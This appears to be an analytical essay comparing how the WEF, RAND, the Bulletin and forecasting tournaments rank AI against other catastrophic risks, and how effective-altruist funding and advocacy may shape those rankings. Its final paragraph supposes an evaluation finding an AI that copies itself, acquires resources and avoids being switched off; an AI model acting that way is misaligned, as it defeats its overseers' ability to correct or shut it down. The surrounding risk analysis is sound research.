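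The World Economic Forum announced that "AI anxiety soars" in its press release for the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). This refers to AI's rise from 30th on the short-term list to fifth on the long-term list in the same survey, not to a change since the previous year. The Forum says no other risk rose as far between the two lists. AI's ten-year ranking has hardly changed from year to year. It was sixth in the 2024 and 2025 reports and fifth in 2026.

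AI became a separate item in the World Economic Forum's January 2024 report, which used a survey from the previous autumn. Before that, respondents could choose only a broader category. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) notes that "adverse tech advances" ranked eighth in 2022 among risks over the next ten years. Some of AI's apparent arrival in the rankings was therefore relabelling, since people who had been worried about AI for years could not select it earlier.

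Respondents also choose the single risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in the current year. AI entered that top ten for the first time in 2026, in eighth place, according to a chapter of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). But only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose it, and it could have missed the list if a couple of dozen people had chosen differently.

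A survey about the next ten years doesn't measure extinction risk. Someone who accepts Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an AI catastrophe within a century, and spreads it evenly, should expect about a 1% chance in the next decade, while extreme weather is certain to do serious damage in that time. This person could reasonably put weather first in the Forum's survey and AI first in a survey about extinction. Respondents also rate severity from 1 to 7, so someone who gives a ruinous drought a 7 cannot rate human extinction any higher.

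The rest of the ten-year list also shows that most respondents weren't thinking about extinction, since the top ten includes inequality and pollution but not war or infectious disease. An industry summary, *World Economic Forum Releases Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), links the worry about AI to lost jobs, social disruption, security threats and gaps in governance. Those are good reasons to rank AI high, but they have little to do with the worry that led Tallinn to approach Price.

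The Forum has fewer ties to the network than the *Bulletin* does. Its partners on the report are the insurance broker Marsh and the insurer Zurich, which have a business reason to care about losses in the next few years. The Oxford Martin School, which once included FHI, advised on several earlier editions. That connection could influence which risks appear on the form, but could hardly influence how 1,300 people answer it.

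### RAND and the Global Challenges Foundation

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, required the American government to produce a risk assessment. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND wrote it for the Department of Homeland Security, and it was published in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They examined AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. They judged the first four risks to be growing and the two natural hazards to be steady.

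Willis and colleagues didn't say which of the six risks was largest. They thought AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people with little power over their own future, but stressed how uncertain this was. Congress had largely written the list of risks in advance, so anyone who cites RAND as ranking AI among the top dangers is mostly citing AI's place on that list.

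AI's place on that list is a little odd. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review for the United Nations by Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani of CSER, quotes the Act's examples. They match RAND's six, except that Congress referred to threats from "emerging technologies" where RAND lists AI. That phrase could also cover engineered organisms or nanotechnology. Sundaram and Mani add that the criteria behind the Act's list are unclear.

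RAND had strong ties to the network by 2024, when it did this work, and was no longer the outsider it would have been ten years earlier. Jason Matheny, its president since 2022, had worked at FHI and was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was set up with money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. However, the Department of Homeland Security paid for the risk assessment, and Willis had studied risk at RAND for many years before Matheny arrived.

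The Global Challenges Foundation is an example of how concern about AI can reach an organisation whose founder had other worries. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born Swedish investor, set it up in 2012. He had written a book about what he saw as the greatest challenges of the time: climate change, other environmental damage, political violence and extreme poverty. In 2015 the foundation published *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin and FHI's Stuart Armstrong.

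Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance that each danger would kill everyone or bring civilisation down permanently. They gave nuclear war a 0.005% chance within a century, synthetic biology 0.01%, and AI a range from 0 to 10%. The top of the AI range is 2,000 times their figure for nuclear war, but the bottom is lower than their figure for asteroids, so AI could rank first or last. Using only the 10% gives a ranking very like Ord's, which is unsurprising because both came partly from the same institute.

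The foundation's more recent annual reports treat AI more narrowly, mainly as a danger in military decision-making, alongside weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse and asteroids. This is closer to the *Bulletin*'s view than to Armstrong's, which is weak evidence that AI ranked high in 2015 because of Armstrong rather than the foundation.

### How the network reaches older institutions

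As at GCRI, a grant can bring AI into an older organisation without changing what its staff think is most dangerous. Manhattan Project scientists helped to start both the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the *Bulletin* in 1945. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (September 2024) announced funding from the Future of Life Institute for 18 months of work on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological engineering, autonomous weapons and cyber security. The grant was to pay for workshops, fellows and research, ending with a summit in Washington in 2026.

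Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the federation's global risk programme, welcomed the grant and said that nobody fully understands what AI will do for us or to us. He was also on the *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board in 2018, and federation experts have long compiled the magazine's count of the world's nuclear weapons. So if both organisations warn about AI in nuclear command, they draw on many of the same people.

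The federation's nuclear experts were well qualified to study this subject and might have done so anyway. But the grant led the federation to publish more on AI in 2025 than it would have with general funds, so somebody counting its publications might wrongly conclude that America's atomic scientists had independently turned to AI. The grant also influenced the kind of AI work they did. Its main subjects all concern AI's effect on other dangers, which suits the federation's decades of expertise in those dangers.

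Advice can have a similar effect without a large grant. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review as a basic introduction to inform a briefing note on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva group with roots in longtermism, collaborated on the project. In their acknowledgements, Sundaram and Mani thank colleagues from both groups and staff from the UN office and the council.

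There is nothing improper about this, since a UN office that wants to learn about existential risk will naturally ask people who study it, and few people do. The review also does little to promote AI as the top risk. Sundaram and Mani list AI first among the field's main subjects, but say they took those subjects from the institutes devoted to existential risk. They also describe a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judged the existential risk from volcanoes, asteroids and space weather to be low. He put AI in a more uncertain group with climate change, biological agents and nuclear war, and Sundaram and Mani don't report any order within that group.

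If the UN office publishes a list of existential hazards that includes AI, governments may cite it as the UN's judgement. Some may then ask their advisers to study AI, and those advisers will find a UN document that supports the choice. By then it would take some effort to discover that CSER was involved near the start.

### The change since 2023

These organisations moved towards AI after 2023, but not very far, and none of the four now puts it clearly first. The *Bulletin*'s board gave AI part of one sentence in its 2016 statement. In 2026 it gave AI a paragraph and mentioned it in two of its four recommendations, one about biological threats and the other about the armed forces. The Forum made AI a separate risk. RAND has no earlier assessment of the same kind for comparison, and AI reached its highest place at the Global Challenges Foundation well before 2023.

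Progress in AI is an obvious cause of this concern. The board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* named GPT-4 as the reason experts had begun to speak of existential risk. Its members could also see AI causing trouble in their own field, in ways that would alarm people who had never read Bostrom. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake audio clip circulated in which a Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. The *Bulletin* gave its annual prize for young writers to an article that discussed the clip.

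The network was campaigning at the same time. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, the same month GPT-4 came out. In the institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025), its leaders call 2023 a watershed for both AI and the institute's mission. A year later the institute claimed that its advocacy had begun to produce "concrete institutional change", and that it had helped to shape the European Union's AI law. A campaigning group has a strong incentive to tell its donors this, so the claim needs support from the officials the group says it influenced.

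The two causes also worked together. When the *Bulletin*'s board wrote that respected experts were worried, the institute's letter and a shorter statement by the Center for AI Safety that May had already made that worry highly visible. Many who signed were leading AI researchers with no history in effective altruism. They may have been responding to GPT-4, but the network wrote the text, collected the names and told the press. Far fewer would have signed if GPT-4 hadn't been released, and the letter may have been how a board of nuclear and climate specialists learned how many AI researchers were concerned.

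The organisations' specific worries are a better clue to the network's influence than the date. If the network had simply persuaded them, we would expect them to express its central fear, that people will lose control of AI. The *Bulletin* and the Forum write mostly about false information, weapons and jobs, which anyone can see in the news. This suggests that AI's visible effects influenced them more. But some of these milder worries could have come from the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against autonomous weapons and the concentration of power.

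However, the Forum's respondents moved AI up only one place in their ten-year ranking between the autumn of 2023 and the autumn of 2025, though AI improved enormously in that time. If they had been responding steadily to the evidence, AI should have moved further, unless the evidence was mainly about dangers more than ten years away. They may have already expected the progress, or other risks may have seemed worse too, which would hide a rise in AI's score. Or most of them may have formed their opinion in 2023, when ChatGPT and the open letters were new, and changed it little afterwards.

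Some comparisons could better separate the effects of advocacy and technical progress. Quantum computing is also advancing quickly, and the World Economic Forum featured it beside AI in 2026, but nobody in the network campaigns about it on a similar scale. If concern about quantum computing rises as its capabilities do, technical progress alone can change the results of such a survey. The Forum also asks business leaders about risks country by country. If concern about AI rises as fast in places where the Future of Life Institute has no presence as in Washington and Brussels, advocacy can't be the main reason. Comparisons with dedicated institutes in other parts of the world would help even more, but Sundaram and Mani found none in Asia or Africa, and American and British authors had written nearly two-thirds of the literature they counted.

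The Federation of American Scientists' 18-month grant for AI work should have run out around March 2026. If it continues the work with money from donors who have no particular interest in AI, its staff probably think the subject matters. If it stops, the grant was most likely the reason it studied AI. The *Bulletin* and the Forum both published their latest assessments in January 2026, before most of this year's events, so their next ones will show whether AI incidents influence them more than three years of steady progress did.

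## Estimates by forecasters and experts of different backgrounds

Surveying individuals avoids one difficulty in comparing institutions, because a researcher can ask each person how likely a catastrophe is and whether they have ties to effective altruism, then check whether the answers are correlated. The fullest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran from June to October 2022.

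### How the tournament worked

The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general.

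Every participant estimated the main dangers for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some of 45 shorter-range questions. They first worked alone, then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read what other teams had written. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

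The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored higher the closer their predictions were.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which AI leaves people alive but permanently powerless, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe. The same people might have given higher estimates for AI under his definition.

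### Which danger came first

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100.

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other causes outside human control | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

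(The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament. The organisers kept those questions out of the main event because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information.)

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their ranking of the two risks therefore depends on whether the outcome in question is the death of a tenth of humanity or extinction.

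The AI specialists gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI and a 3% chance of extinction. The nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that both groups gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than any other single danger.

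The experts' figures aren't quite a ranking, because the 3% comes from people who study AI and the 0.55% from people who study nuclear weapons, and nobody in that comparison weighed one danger against the other. If AI specialists exaggerate the danger they study more than nuclear specialists do, AI could come first even if both groups would have agreed on a different order. The superforecasters' figures don't have this problem, because the same people judged every danger.

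The superforecasters ranked AI, nuclear and natural risks in the same order as Toby Ord, but their ratios hardly matched his, since Ord thought AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Hadshar, by contrast, writes that they agreed with Ord about the ratios, though not about the size of the risks. The superforecasters and Ord also disagreed about the second-greatest risk. Ord put engineered pandemics well above nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered disease.

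### How large they thought the danger was

The specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument hardly narrowed the difference, and the institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Despite this gap, the two groups largely agreed about what to do. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. AI also came first when participants were asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks, except in the superforecasters' later answers, which put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they may have thought that nuclear war deserved more money in total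 but that AI was currently short of it. This is the effective altruists' argument from neglectedness, though most of the superforecasters had never been to an effective altruist event.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of AI specialists by this measure, a group of only five people, the median for extinction from AI was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI specialists. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The opinions of the 88 superforecasters are therefore not fully independent.

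These estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given examples of rare events. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The ranking of the dangers is probably more reliable than the size of the estimates, because it would stay the same if the format raised or lowered every estimate by a similar factor.

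### Ties to effective altruism

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had recruited experts partly through existential-risk organisations, and 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours on related causes in the previous year. Karger called them "a convenience sample" and said the institute didn't claim they represented experts in general.

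The group with more effective altruists gave higher estimates, but it also had more expertise, and the medians can't separate the two effects. Suppose 42 of every 100 AI specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup. If all 42 gave higher estimates than the other specialists, only about one in seven of the others would have reached the overall median of 3%, and the others' own median could be far lower. If attendance made no difference, their median would also be 3%.

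This problem affects the superforecasters' median much less. Even if all the attendees among them gave the highest answers, leaving them out would only move the median from the 50th-lowest answer in every 100 to about the 46th. Effective altruists therefore can't be the main reason the superforecasters ranked AI as the top extinction risk. This is the tournament's best evidence that people outside the network share its ranking, at least on the strictest definition of the danger.

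However, the superforecasters who never went to a meetup were not isolated from the network. They may still have read Bostrom, and all the superforecasters spent months in a contest with AI as one of its main subjects. Attendance can also overstate the network's influence, since someone can go to one meetup and dislike it.

Even a strong correlation between attendance and worry about AI could have arisen in two ways. People might join effective altruism because they care about global poverty, then come to share their new friends' worry about AI. Or they might read about AI, become frightened and join because effective altruists were the only people discussing it. This second route, selection by belief, is easiest to see among people whose jobs depend on the belief. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which is linked to a 2026 summit for leaders in the field,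 pointed out that AI safety leaders are selected for high concern, which raises their average concern above that of other experts.

To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they joined and again some years later. The tournament is a weak substitute. Its participants rarely persuaded each other, which is slight evidence against the idea that contact with worried people is enough to make someone worried. But several participants complained that the discussion threads were slow and mostly anonymous, and four months of such discussion can't have had as much influence as years of friendship or a job might.

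In the tournament, the experts' estimates were about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for AI and seven times as high for nuclear war. If membership in effective altruism had mainly inflated estimates of AI risk, the gap should have been larger for AI. It was larger in percentage points, but the ratios were almost the same. A commenter on the institute's announcement found the nuclear figure surprising, because effective altruists usually think nuclear extinction less likely than that. Perhaps people who spend their careers working on any danger tend to rate it highly, though they may also know more about it.

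Temperament may also matter. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. Dropouts could have strengthened this pattern, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments that it could happen. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, so the role of temperament remains a guess.

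### AI researchers, and an earlier survey in Oxford

Researchers who build AI are a useful comparison because most of them didn't enter the field through effective altruism. The largest survey of them comes from AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues there invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, regardless of their views on risk. About 15% of them (2,778 people) replied.

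The respondents' median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. Another randomly chosen group estimated the probability of the same outcome happening specifically because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, and the wording must have affected the answers.

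The 5% looks close to the tournament specialists' 3% and much higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%. This suggests the specialists' worry wasn't limited to people recruited through existential-risk organisations. But the survey counted loss of power as well as extinction, and researchers who worry about AI were probably more willing to fill it in. The public also gave 5% for extinction when it answered in percentages, so some respondents may have used the number just to mean "unlikely but possible". The medians were the same in the group's 2022 survey, before ChatGPT, despite the year of startling progress in between.

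The AI researchers also did not have to compare AI with nuclear war or disease. Their answers show that many of them take the danger from AI seriously, but not whether they rank it first.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chances of several kinds of disaster by 2100. The median estimate for extinction was 5% each for superintelligent AI and weapons made by nanotechnology, 2% for engineered pandemics and 1% for nuclear wars. For disasters that would kill at least a billion people, the median was again 5% for AI, but 10% for both nuclear wars and engineered pandemics.

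Bostrom's institute ran that conference, so the attendees were part of the network's early circle and can't serve as an independent check on it. They already ranked AI joint first as an extinction risk years before modern language models existed, so recent progress can't explain why they ranked it so high. Fourteen years later, the superforecasters similarly ranked nuclear war above AI for mass death and below it for extinction, though their estimate for extinction from AI was about a thirteenth of the attendees'.

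### Why the two sides still disagreed

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The organisers found the worried participants with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how much effective altruists differ from other people, but the project can help explain why such a gap persists.

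The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, some of it by video. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited a change outside the project, the new attention to the danger from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

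Rosenberg and colleagues don't think ignorance explains the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. Both sides thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%.

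The two groups differed much more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out when humans arrived. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

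Many of the sceptics did not dismiss the risk this century, either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone with that view may support much the same policies as someone whose estimate is 25%, and a survey that recorded only probabilities would not show this.

On both sides, a change of mind among their own peers was one of the events that would most alter people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to have learned something new, though conformity could produce the same result. Either way, two members of the same circle who both fear AI may be partly reporting each other's opinion. In the original tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk expected other participants' long-range forecasts of it to be higher than they were. People whose colleagues share their fear might easily make that mistake.

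### When forecasters underestimate AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that by 2025 an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

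Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 commentary by a rationalist blogger who thought AI far more dangerous than either group did, describes early signs of this. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of training the largest models in 2024 was $35 million, but a leak had already put the cost for GPT-4 at $63 million. The commentary also quotes a superforecaster who said that many of his colleagues took recent progress for another round of hype. He was no more impressed by the experts, and hadn't noticed any with substantial expertise in machine learning.

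The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions, which covered the next three years, and their estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' short-range errors therefore don't show that they also underestimated the risk of extinction.

Catastrophe also requires more than a capable machine, as in Baum and Barrett's fault tree, so an error about capabilities changes only one of the probabilities being multiplied. The sceptics in the follow-up gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, if nothing else changed. But the other probabilities might well change, because AI that arrives in 2030 has seventy years to do harm before 2100 and leaves less time to make it safe. An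 error about timing can therefore matter more than this calculation implies.

After the tournament, the organisers asked people how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if they knew that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming faster progress thus more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate, but it was still a sixth of the specialists'. The comparison is rough because the later question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction.

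A demonstration of dangerous behaviour would probably affect the sceptics more than another high score in mathematics. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides how they would react if METR or a similar group found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. They said that if it happened, their estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe would rise roughly tenfold, to 1%, which is a twentieth of the worried group's final figure.
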